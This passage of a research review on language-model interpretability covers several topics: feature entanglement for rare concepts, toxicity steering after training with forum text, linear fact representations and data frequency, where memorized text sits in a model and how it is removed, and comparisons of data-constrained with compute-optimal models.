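The researchers then varied how much data one chain contributed and trained ten networks at each setting. With little data, that chain's features were more entangled than the other features. As the data increased, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the others' average of about 0.8.

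That average is nearly twice the theoretical minimum. Twelve directions chosen at random in four dimensions would average about 0.84, so even the features with plenty of data were not neatly separated.

The extra data from the neglected chain could only repeat the same four sequences, so repetition reduced entanglement in this experiment. But each feature represented one whole sequence, much like a data-point feature. The result therefore doesn't show that repetition can separate a general property from other properties that happen to occur with it.

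### Adding toxic text to a language model

Li and colleagues tested the idea in language models, using toxicity as the rare concept. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20.1 billion tokens of filtered web text, close to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They varied the forum's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each level.

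Each attention head had its own probe, trained to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones. The probes' average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher with 25% forum text than with none. But more heads reached high accuracy, which is useful because steering works through the most accurate heads.

Steering shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. The researchers steered 30 heads away from toxicity and scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text.

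| Steering | Forum text | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On Toxigen, weakly steering the model trained with 10% forum text worked better than strongly steering the model trained with none, and it raised the loss far less. The advantage was much smaller on the other prompts, where at a loss of just under 2.9 the model trained without forum text did slightly better, scoring 13.3 against 14.3 (lower is better).

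Strong steering also raised the loss by 0.61 in the model with forum text but by only 0.28 in the other. This fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, because steering along a less entangled direction should disturb other abilities less. It doesn't refute the explanation, though, because the same steering setting may have moved the activations further in one model than in the other.

Adding forum text stopped helping at about 10%. Beyond that, steered output became more toxic again, though still less toxic than with no forum text. With two common fine-tuning methods, the best share of forum text was 15% on Toxigen and 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts. Lower entanglement alone wouldn't explain a turning point. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on more abuse produces more of it before steering, and eventually this outweighs the gain from better steering.

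The experiment also has confounds. Because the amount of web text stayed constant, adding forum text raised the total by 28%, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers compared models at equal token counts on a test of general knowledge, but not on the probes. Forum posts also differ from filtered web pages in slang, style and subject matter, as well as in toxicity.

Most importantly, probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so each has an entanglement of 0.71. Only the second feature affects the second coordinate, so a probe using just that coordinate can read the second feature perfectly despite the overlap. The probes in the larger models therefore show only that toxicity became easier to read. Li and colleagues conclude that their toy result carries over to these models, but to show that toxicity became less entangled,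 they would have had to measure its overlap with the other features.

### Facts that models represent simply

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied a related question: when does a model represent a factual relation in a simple, linear form? If a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its activations pass through many nonlinear layers before it predicts "trumpet". For some relations, one linear formula can replace most of that computation:

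o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the activation at the subject's name in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. The same W and b have to work for every musician. To find them, the researchers took eight examples of each relation, calculated how small changes in s would affect o, and averaged the results.

The researchers evaluated each formula in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the formula predicts the same word as the model. Causality is how often they can use the formula to edit the subject's activation so that the model gives a different subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They relied mainly on causality because, early in training, a model that keeps predicting the same word can get a high faithfulness score without representing the relation.

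The researchers then counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, which for the OLMo models meant searching about 2 trillion tokens. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of times subject and object appeared together. It was less closely related to the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Above a certain average number of joint appearances, the causality score averaged more than 0.9:

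| Model | Joint appearances needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, these thresholds applied both early and late in training, so the number of mentions seems to matter more than how long the model has trained. Because the thresholds are averages for whole relations, an individual fact may need fewer mentions. Larger models may also need fewer, but three models are too few to establish that.

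The relationship was strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use it in reverse, to estimate how often an object appeared in the training data. Their estimates, based on the scores for these formulas and the model's predictions, were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time.

A model can know rare facts that it doesn't represent linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. Each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

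These results are correlational, because testing cause and effect would have required retraining the models on altered data, which would have been very expensive. Commonly mentioned facts probably also appear in more varied sentences, and some relations may be easier to represent linearly regardless of frequency. Linearity is also different from low entanglement, since a linear formula can work well even if its directions overlap with those of unrelated features.

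### Overlap is normal

Overlap between features is common in ordinary language models, so it isn't by itself a sign of scarce data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* examined the output layers of four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia). An output layer has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, so tens of thousands of directions share at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap was roughly one divided by the number of dimensions, which makes a typical overlap about 1/64, or 0.016, in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The paper measured this only for tokens, so more abstract features in the middle layers could overlap more or less.

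The same study used a toy network to show that rare features can be more entangled even when data are unlimited. The network received new examples at every step, and its most common features ended up nearly at right angles while the rarest overlapped much more. Common features affect the loss more often, so when space is limited, separating them lowers the loss more than separating rare ones. In one set of experiments, training for four times as long did not change the final loss.

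This suggests that a feature's share of the data matters, whereas Merullo and colleagues' thresholds suggest that the number of mentions matters. The difference is important for repeated data because going through a whole corpus ten times multiplies the mentions of every concept by ten but leaves each concept's share unchanged. If the share matters rather than the number of mentions, rare features would stay as entangled as before.

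Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of encyclopedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the network gave them overlapping directions, and the presence of one helped it reconstruct the other. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental overlap, caused by a lack of space, from structural overlap, which reflects real relationships in the data. The entanglement measure can't distinguish the two, so a rare word could score highly just because it is closely related to another word.

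Weight decay complicates comparisons between models. Prieto and colleagues found more of this useful overlap in networks trained with weight decay, but in the scaling study's toy network, strong weight decay eliminated the rarer features. Kim and colleagues showed that models trained on scarce data may need much stronger weight decay than usual. If such a model arranges its features differently, the cause could therefore be its weight decay rather than the repeated text.

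The measure also depends on the scale of each coordinate, a general problem that *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) discusses. For the earlier features at (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), if one layer multiplied the second coordinate by ten and the next layer divided it by ten, the network would behave exactly as before, but the measured entanglement would fall from 0.71 to 0.10. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one model than between models.

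### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that standard training tends to produce badly organized representations, even in networks that perform perfectly. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with separate mechanisms, for example by counting pencils one way and chickens another. They call it entangled if changing one thing also changes something that should be independent, for example if changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the background. This meaning of entanglement is broader than one based on the angle between two directions.

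Kumar and colleagues take their main evidence from small networks that each draw a single image, by receiving a pixel's position and returning its colour. Users of the website Picbreeder bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and one line of descent produced a skull. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture, to reproduce the skull.

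The two skulls look identical, but the networks generate them very differently. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the two sides match only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the whole image. Two other images showed similar differences.

The evidence from language models is less direct, because the researchers have no well-organized model with the same behaviour to compare them with. Kumar and colleagues cite studies of models' internals in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, such as a rule that applies only within a certain range, instead of one general method. Other evidence comes from the models' answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts but got the same sum wrong every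 time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned either one general method of addition or separate methods that cover more cases.

They expect fractured representations to do the most harm where training data are sparse, because a network can't apply a general method there if it has learned that method only for other contexts. The skull experiment doesn't test this. The trained network was given the correct colour for every pixel, and the comparison varied how the researchers obtained the network, not how much data it had.

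One objection the paper considers is that the trained network might look orderly if the researchers examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen, using two features on separate neurons. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features remain perfectly separate. Kumar and colleagues reply that the skull also became distorted when they changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on which neurons they examine.

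A harder objection is that training on one skull puts little pressure on a network to learn symmetry as a rule. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls might have to learn it, perhaps through something like grokking. The researchers suggest training such a network but leave it to future work. Language models are trained on many examples of most concepts, so the hypothesis seems most plausible for rare concepts, but nobody has yet tested it directly on those.

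### New sentences or the same sentences again?

None of these studies shows whether repeating the same sentences about a rare concept is as good as adding new ones. Li and colleagues gave their language models additional forum posts rather than a controlled mixture of old and new posts. Merullo and colleagues count a hundred copies of one sentence the same as a hundred different sentences. They speculate that how a text presents a fact has little effect on linearity, but did not test this. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with invented biographies give some reason to doubt that repetition is as good, since even 1,350 passes over a single wording did not teach a model to answer questions about the facts.

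Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Adversarial Concept Search*. They trained small models on artificial commands that combine words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". Every model saw 100,000 training examples, but these covered between 4% and 80% of the possible commands, so each command in the smallest set appeared 20 times as often as each command in the largest. The models failed more often on commands that combined concepts they represented with similar directions, which is evidence that overlap can cause errors. These directions were arranged differently in models trained on 8% and 80% of the commands, but a different arrangement isn't necessarily more entangled. The experiment also varied how many combinations of familiar words the models saw, not the number of sentences about one rare concept.

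A simple calculation suggests why new sentences should help more. Suppose that every sentence about a rare disease contains the disease and nine other features, all equally strong and at right angles to one another, and that no two sentences share any of the other nine. If we estimate the direction for the disease by averaging the activations over n different sentences, the cosine between our estimate and the true direction is

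1/√(1 + 9/n)

| Different sentences | Readings of each | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.996 |

All three rows involve 1,000 readings, but rereading the same sentences doesn't change the average. Only different sentences cancel out the other features. Training is more sophisticated than averaging, though. Most of the other features will also appear elsewhere in a language model's training data, so the model may be able to separate the disease from them after only a few sentences.

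Repetition could still help by strengthening a concept that the model has already seen in enough different sentences. General features appeared in Jermyn's toy networks after about ten different examples, while Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are in the thousands. Language models may need a moderate number of different sentences to separate a concept from its surroundings, and then many more readings to represent it strongly. If so, extra passes would help with a concept that appears in fifty different documents but do little for one that appears in two.

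## Where does memorized text sit in a trained model, and can it be separated from general ability?

Memorized text is spread over many layers of a language model, but researchers can stop most recitation of it by removing a limited set of weights. The edited model reasons about as well as before, though it gets worse at arithmetic and at recalling less common facts. The methods tested so far have failed to delete one chosen passage without affecting similar ones.

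Most of this evidence comes from inside real language models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. These models had enough data to train mainly on fresh text, with some passages repeated many times, so applying the results to a model trained repeatedly on its whole corpus is an inference.

### How many copies it takes

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how memorization of a passage depends on the number of copies in the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For some of the models, they added passages such as book extracts, invented biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences between these groups must come from the number of copies, not from some passages being easier to remember.

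The table shows how well loss identifies the passages seen by the larger model, which was trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that a random inserted passage has a lower loss than a random passage the researchers left out, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 63% |
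| 16 | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model must see more copies of a text to recite it than to show a detectably lower loss on it. For encyclopedia extracts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss after four copies, but a difference in recitation appeared only at 16 copies.

On nearly every test, models trained on the larger corpus memorized passages less well than models trained on the smaller one, given the same number of copies. With 64 copies, a passage appears about once every 1.6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 8 billion in the larger one, which gives the model more time to forget it between copies. The larger model memorized passages after fewer copies than the smaller model did. The finished model did not retain passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training,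 but it retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

A model can rarely recite a passage after seeing a single copy. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and showed it a new passage once, in a batch of 128. At its peak, the model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of the passage. They also examined passages that the model could recite although they seemed very rare. More than half followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Most of the others were slight variants of common text or had an obvious pattern, such as a list of numbers. Either the passage had been undercounted, or the model was predicting the text instead of remembering it.

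### Why some passages need repeating

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, investigated why some passages need many copies to be memorized and others apparently don't. They counted a passage as memorized if a Pythia model, given 32 tokens of it, produced exactly the next 32. They called a memorized passage "recited" if it had more than five copies in the training text and "recollected" if it had five or fewer. They studied 32 passages of each kind and 64 that the model hadn't memorized.

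Every training update moves the model's parameters in some direction, and for any passage there is a direction that lowers its loss fastest. Eichin and colleagues measured the alignment between these two directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A positive value means the update helps the model predict the passage, zero means it has no effect, and a negative value means it makes the model forget the passage. The table gives typical values for the 1-billion-parameter model through most of training.

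| Passages | Alignment with an update from the passage itself | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorized | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on other text therefore keeps overwriting the recited passages, and each new copy restores them. Weight decay also weakens them. The recollected passages seem to occupy directions that other training barely changes, so a few copies are enough for the model to retain them.

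This explanation fits the recited passages better than the recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues chose the recollected passages from those that the finished model could still recite, so later training couldn't have overwritten them, and their survival doesn't show that rare passages usually last. Wei and colleagues chose their passages at random, and those that appeared only early in training faded. Some recollected passages may also be templates or variants of common text, like those Huang and colleagues found, since a count of exact copies would miss these.

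The measurements also rely on simulated training updates, because the published Pythia checkpoints don't include everything needed to reproduce the real ones. The researchers inserted the passages into these simulated updates, which left out momentum, the part of an update carried over from earlier steps.

### Early in training and low in the network

The model began to predict memorized passages better than others within the first 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, it correctly predicted more than 80% of their tokens, almost twice the share for passages it never memorized. Exact recitation came later because it requires 32 correct tokens in a row. The model's scores on a test of basic grammar first levelled off around step 10,000, so memorization and generalization developed together, unlike in grokking.

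These figures describe passages from the original training text and don't show that a model loses its ability to memorize later in training. When Huang and colleagues inserted new passages at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, the later checkpoints memorized longer stretches.

Memorization was spread across the network but was strongest in the lower layers, where the recited passages were also overwritten the most. Much of the learning took place in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, unlike attention heads.

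To test whether they had found the right parameters, Eichin and colleagues set to zero the ones whose changes had done most to lower the loss on the memorized passages. Using information from the first 2,000 steps, they had to zero about one parameter in 5,000 to stop nearly all recitation in the 1-billion-parameter model. With information from later in training, they needed to zero only one in 50,000 (fewer than 20,000 parameters). The smaller edits raised the loss on passages that the model hadn't memorized by less than 0.1.

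This is a very small share of the network, but the test was lenient. The researchers chose the parameters using the same 64 passages they then used to measure recitation, so the result doesn't show that other memorized text would disappear too. Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will complete 32 in a row only about 3% of the time, even though it still predicts most of the passage correctly.

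The same model could recite only 6 of the 64 passages after the researchers zeroed a single attention head in its first layer, but its loss on other text rose by about 0.25. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, none of the heads they tested had this effect when zeroed. They searched only three layers of each model, so an equally important head could be elsewhere, but memorization may well be spread more widely in larger models.

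### Removing weights that few passages use

The strongest case for separation comes from a method that doesn't target particular passages. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the weights of a language model by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. A small change to the weights raises the loss a lot in a high-curvature direction but hardly at all in a flat one.

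Earlier research had linked memorization to high curvature, because a slight change to the weights can stop a model from recognizing the exact example it stored. Merullo and colleagues instead removed the directions of low curvature, because they averaged curvature over a large sample of text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 10,000 passages, while another has a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for the rest. The first has an average curvature of 1 and the second only 0.01. A direction that only one passage depends on therefore has a lower average curvature than a direction that many passages share, even when its curvature for that one passage is very high.

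Calculating curvature exactly is impossible for a large model because it requires a number for every pair of weights. A single matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, and so about 1.6 × 10^15 pairs. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

Here F is the curvature for one weight matrix. A describes how the activations entering the matrix vary together, and G describes how the gradients at the matrix's output vary together. These gradients measure how the loss would respond to changes in the output. In the example, A and G together have only 116 million entries. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies the whole of A.

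The edit had three steps:

1. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model, to calculate A and G for its MLP layers.
2. They rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of components. Each component pairs one of the main directions of A with one of the main directions of G, and its curvature is the product of the strengths of the two.
3. In layers 23 to 25, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

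Given a 64-token prompt from a memorized training passage, the model reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly for 99.9% of passages before the edit and 3.4% after it. For famous historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An existing method that trains a model to forget a given list of passages did nearly as well on similar training passages (6.0%), but the model still reproduced 60% of the quotations.

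The effect on other abilities varied a great deal:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The researchers can't say whether the model had memorized such sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for other text, since either would look flat on average. The edit also reduced recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. This agrees with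 the earlier finding by Merullo, Smith and colleagues that models represent frequently mentioned facts in a simpler form.

### What the edit costs

The separation is less clean than the benchmark scores suggest. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary held-out text from 19.0 to 22.8, close to the 23.2 of the unedited 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. By this measure, the larger model lost most of its advantage over one about a seventh of its size. Some of the increase probably comes from losing rare facts and fixed phrases, which help predict text but matter little in a test of logic.

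Curvature may not be essential either. Merullo and colleagues tried a simpler edit that uses only the weight matrix, removing its weakest components. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it performed about as well as the curvature method, leaving 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations still memorized, at a slightly lower perplexity. On the 1-billion-parameter model, though, the curvature method was clearly better at suppressing quotations.

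It was also better in an image classifier trained with wrong labels on a tenth of its images. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label for 82% of those images. Afterwards, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so memorization had been masking some of the classifier's general ability.

### General circuits inside memorizing ones

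*Reason to Rote* provides some of the evidence that memorization and general ability are intertwined. In its small transformers, the circuits used for memorization appeared to contain the general ones. One of these networks trained for about 600 epochs on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. The task is artificial, but the training repeated the whole dataset far more often than language-model training does.

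By step 4,000, the network correctly answered nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. It later learned the wrong answers but still calculated the right ones. Just before the last layer, the researchers could read the correct first digit from the activations for about half of these sums, and the memorized digit for only a tenth. The last layer then replaced the correct digit with the memorized one.

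The model memorized wrong answers by making small exceptions to general rules. For example, the training set gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028 instead of 7564. One neuron normally responds strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorization, its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its overall activation pattern stayed much the same.

In a second task, the network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question of this kind, it has to work out who the mentor is. Recalling a memorized wrong answer doesn't require that step, yet removing the mentor's identity from the network's activations made it worse at recalling those answers too.

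Huang and colleagues found a similar dependence in Pythia models. They prompted a model with the opening of a memorized passage and replaced its activations at one prompt token with activations from unrelated text. Only some of the memorized tokens changed, and fewer changed further into the passage. They also swapped components between this model and a matching one that had never trained on the passage. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that over half of the swaps that produced memorized tokens relied only on general language components.

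The kind of text that models memorize fits this account. In five of the six checkpoints that Huang and colleagues tested, the model memorized longer stretches of ordinary prose than of scrambled text. If a model simply looked up a passage by some unusual string of tokens, scrambled text should be at least as easy to store.

### Starting a passage and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether starting a memorized passage and continuing it are separate operations. They found 4,047 encyclopedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, could complete perfectly, and shortened each prompt until removing one more token would make the model stop reproducing the passage. They then searched for the connections that determined whether the model started reproducing the memorized text, and for those that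 kept it doing so once it had received the next memorized token.

The smallest circuit for starting a memorized passage had 141 connections, 0.43% of those in the model, and the smallest for continuing one had 14. Disrupting the circuit for starting also impaired continuing, cutting the share of memorized tokens the model predicted from 97% to about 13%. Disrupting the 14 connections for continuing had only a moderate effect on whether the model started.

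Blocking recitation also worked well on other kinds of text. Disrupting the 14 connections cut the share of memorized tokens the model predicted from 78% to 10% on computer code and from 90% to 4% on general web pages. Causing recitation was much harder. Activating either circuit never raised that share above about a quarter in text where the model had stopped following the memorized text.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small mechanism triggers recitation, while the text itself is stored throughout the model. That would explain why recitation is easy to stop even though the memorized text is hard to erase. The evidence for such small circuits is uncertain, though. With a different measure of success, the circuit for starting recitation grew to thousands of connections, and both circuits largely failed when the researchers disrupted the model in other ways. Many of the passages were also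 formulaic biographies of athletes, so some of these connections may handle templates more than memorized text.

### Can a model forget one passage and keep its neighbours?

Wei and colleagues set a harder test for removing memorized text. They took book passages and biographies that their largest model had seen 256 times and tried to make it forget half of them while keeping the rest. Three existing methods all weakened the model's memory of the target texts, but they also damaged its memory of the others, and none came close to removing only the targets.

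Passages of the same kind probably share many of the components that produce them, so removing one can easily harm another. Merullo and colleagues' edit avoids this problem because it suppresses memorized text in bulk, and separating recitation as a whole from reasoning is easier than separating two biographies from each other.

### How both sides can be right

Memorization can depend on general ability and still be removable without harming it. Suppose that reciting a passage requires 100 components, 90 of which also support general ability. Tracing the recitation will show that it depends heavily on those 90, but removing the remaining 10 will stop the recitation and leave general ability intact.

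In *Reason to Rote*, researchers replaced the activations of the addition network's MLP neurons with activations from before it had memorized the wrong answers. The memorized answers largely disappeared, and accuracy on new sums was 100%. Memorization builds on the network's general ability to add, which doesn't depend on memorization, so removing what memorization adds does far less harm than removing that ability.

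The two sides also count different things as memorized. Almost everyone would count a page recited word for word. It is less clear whether the name of a little-known company's chief executive counts, because the model may be able to use that fact in any sentence. Merullo and colleagues removed roughly what they meant to if such facts are memories, but their edit did considerable unintended damage if the facts are part of general ability. The experiment can't settle which is true because the answer depends on how memorization is defined.

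Stopping a model from reciting memorized text is also different from erasing that text. When the prompt started at a different point, the average stretch recited by Merullo and colleagues' edited model rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Two older methods that Huang and colleagues tested did worse, with increases from 19 to 35 tokens and from 23 to 36. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

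Memorized text might be easier to remove from language models trained on scarce data, but nobody appears to have tried. These models benefit from unusually strong weight decay, and Merullo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay usually made the separation between memorization and general ability sharper in their image classifiers.

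## Do data-constrained models differ inside from compute-optimal ones?

Nobody knows yet. No published study appears to have trained matching language models on repeated and fresh text and then compared their features, measured how similar their representations are, or used probes to test what information they contain. The closest direct measurement is by Hernandez and colleagues, who found weaker induction heads in models trained many times on a small part of their text.

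Most of the remaining evidence comes from models that differ in other ways, such as training length or optimizer. It shows that models with the same loss can differ inside, but any conclusion drawn from it about repeated text is an inference.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison needs two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens with the same recipe. Only the share of unique tokens should vary. Suppose the repeated model has 1 billion parameters and goes through 4 billion tokens five times. By Chai and Xiong's estimate, each repeated token is then worth roughly half a new one. Three fresh-data models would make useful comparisons:

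| Fresh-data model | Tokens, each read once | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Same training length | 20 billion | Replacing new text with repeats |
| Same unique text | 4 billion | Training past the first epoch |
| Same loss | about 12 billion | Internal differences that loss doesn't reveal |

Chai and Xiong used the first two as baselines for loss. The third matters because the repeated model predicts new text less well than the first, and that alone may make it look different inside. The third isn't a perfect match either, since it trains for only 12 billion tokens.

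Kim and colleagues found that data-constrained models do best with much stronger weight decay, which makes it awkward to use the same training recipe for both kinds of model. Researchers would need to train the fresh-data models with both the weaker and the stronger weight decay to separate its effects from those of repetition.

Chance also complicates the comparison, because two models trained on identical text from different random starting points usually represent the same feature in different directions. Comparing their activations number by number is therefore meaningless. One solution is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether texts that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change the score. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA and related measures on models that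 differed in their earliest training data, so the tools for the missing study already exist. A difference between a model trained on repeated data and one trained on fresh data could be attributed to repetition only if it were larger than the difference between two fresh-data models with different random starting points.

Researchers have already run well-matched comparisons of loss, such as those in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) fixed the share of high-quality text in the mixture and replaced unique tokens with repeats. Repeated maths text could largely replace new maths text. Two passes over Wikipedia text raised the loss modestly, but more passes raised it much more. A comparison of models' internals using one kind of text might therefore not hold for another.

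### The Pythia twins

The Pythia family is the closest thing to a ready-made comparison, with eight model sizes and a deduplicated version of each. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes how every model was trained for 143,000 steps with the same batch size. The deduplicated models saw documents again in a partial second epoch, but the documents were not necessarily split into the same sequences.

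On most published measures, the twins are close:

- **Benchmarks.** *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found the deduplicated models at most slightly ahead.
- **Recitation.** *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the deduplicated models memorized a smaller share of their training sequences. Other trends in memorization were the same, and the researchers suggest that the extra half-epoch may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication.
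- **Repetitive output.** *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* started from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, given only the last two. The 410-million-parameter model got stuck repeating one token from 46% of starts, and its deduplicated twin from 43%. By contrast, Pythia-160M got stuck from 43% of starts and GPT-Neo-125M, a similar-sized model trained on the same corpus, from only 5%.

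All three describe the models' behaviour, not their internal representations. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) examined how the distribution of weights changes during training and found similar patterns with and without duplicates in the data. However, its models trained with duplicates had 14 and 31 million parameters, while those trained without had 70 million or more, so it didn't compare models that differed only in duplication.

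Existing checkpoints allow a cleaner comparison. *Pythia* (2023) marks where the second epoch began, at about step 99,000. Up to that point, one model in each pair has been trained on the duplicates, and the other has been trained on almost all of its data only once. Comparing the two at that step would remove the effect of the extra half-epoch, though it would still test scattered duplicates instead of repetition of a whole corpus. Wei and colleagues' Hubble models would allow a similar test, since some were trained on inserted passages repeated up to 256 times and others of the same size weren't. Their data and checkpoints are public.

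### How representations spread and contract during training

Another approach is to measure how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran thousands of texts through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token. They then found the main directions along which these activations varied and calculated each direction's share of the total variance, p_i. The effective rank is

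exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If two directions each have half the variance, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% of the variance and the other has 10%, it is about 1.4, because the activations lie mostly along a single line. Activations in a model with thousands of dimensions can therefore have an effective rank far below that number.

While loss fell fairly steadily in the OLMo and Pythia models, effective rank dropped sharply at the very start of training, rose two- to threefold, and then fell again as the variance became concentrated in fewer directions. The same three phases appeared across layers in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

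Li and colleagues also tracked a kind of memorization in the Pythia models. For each token, they found the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the training text and counted which tokens followed it there. They then measured how closely the model's probabilities agreed with these counts. Agreement peaked late in the spreading phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on factual questions rose mostly during the later contraction.

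89% of the matching runs were five tokens or shorter, so this kind of memorization means knowing common phrases rather than storing particular passages. A model needs to know such phrases to predict English well. The result therefore doesn't establish that repeated text would keep a model in the spreading phase for longer.

Li and colleagues' explanation also gives little reason to expect the phases to disappear. They reproduced the phases in a small linear model in which some outputs were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than possible outputs. The common outputs separated first, and the rare ones separated later, reusing the directions that were already strongest. Removing either condition eliminated the contraction. Repeating a corpus changes neither condition, so a data-constrained model should probably go through the same phases, though perhaps at different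 times. However, the researchers describe their findings as primarily correlational, and they didn't vary the share of unique text.

Researchers also disagree about how effective rank changes during ordinary training. *NITP* (2026) reports that it falls early and doesn't recover. That study used the activations at every token, whereas Li and colleagues used only the last token of each text, which might explain the disagreement. A comparison between models trained on repeated data and models trained on fresh data could easily depend on the same choice.

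### Does effective rank mean much?

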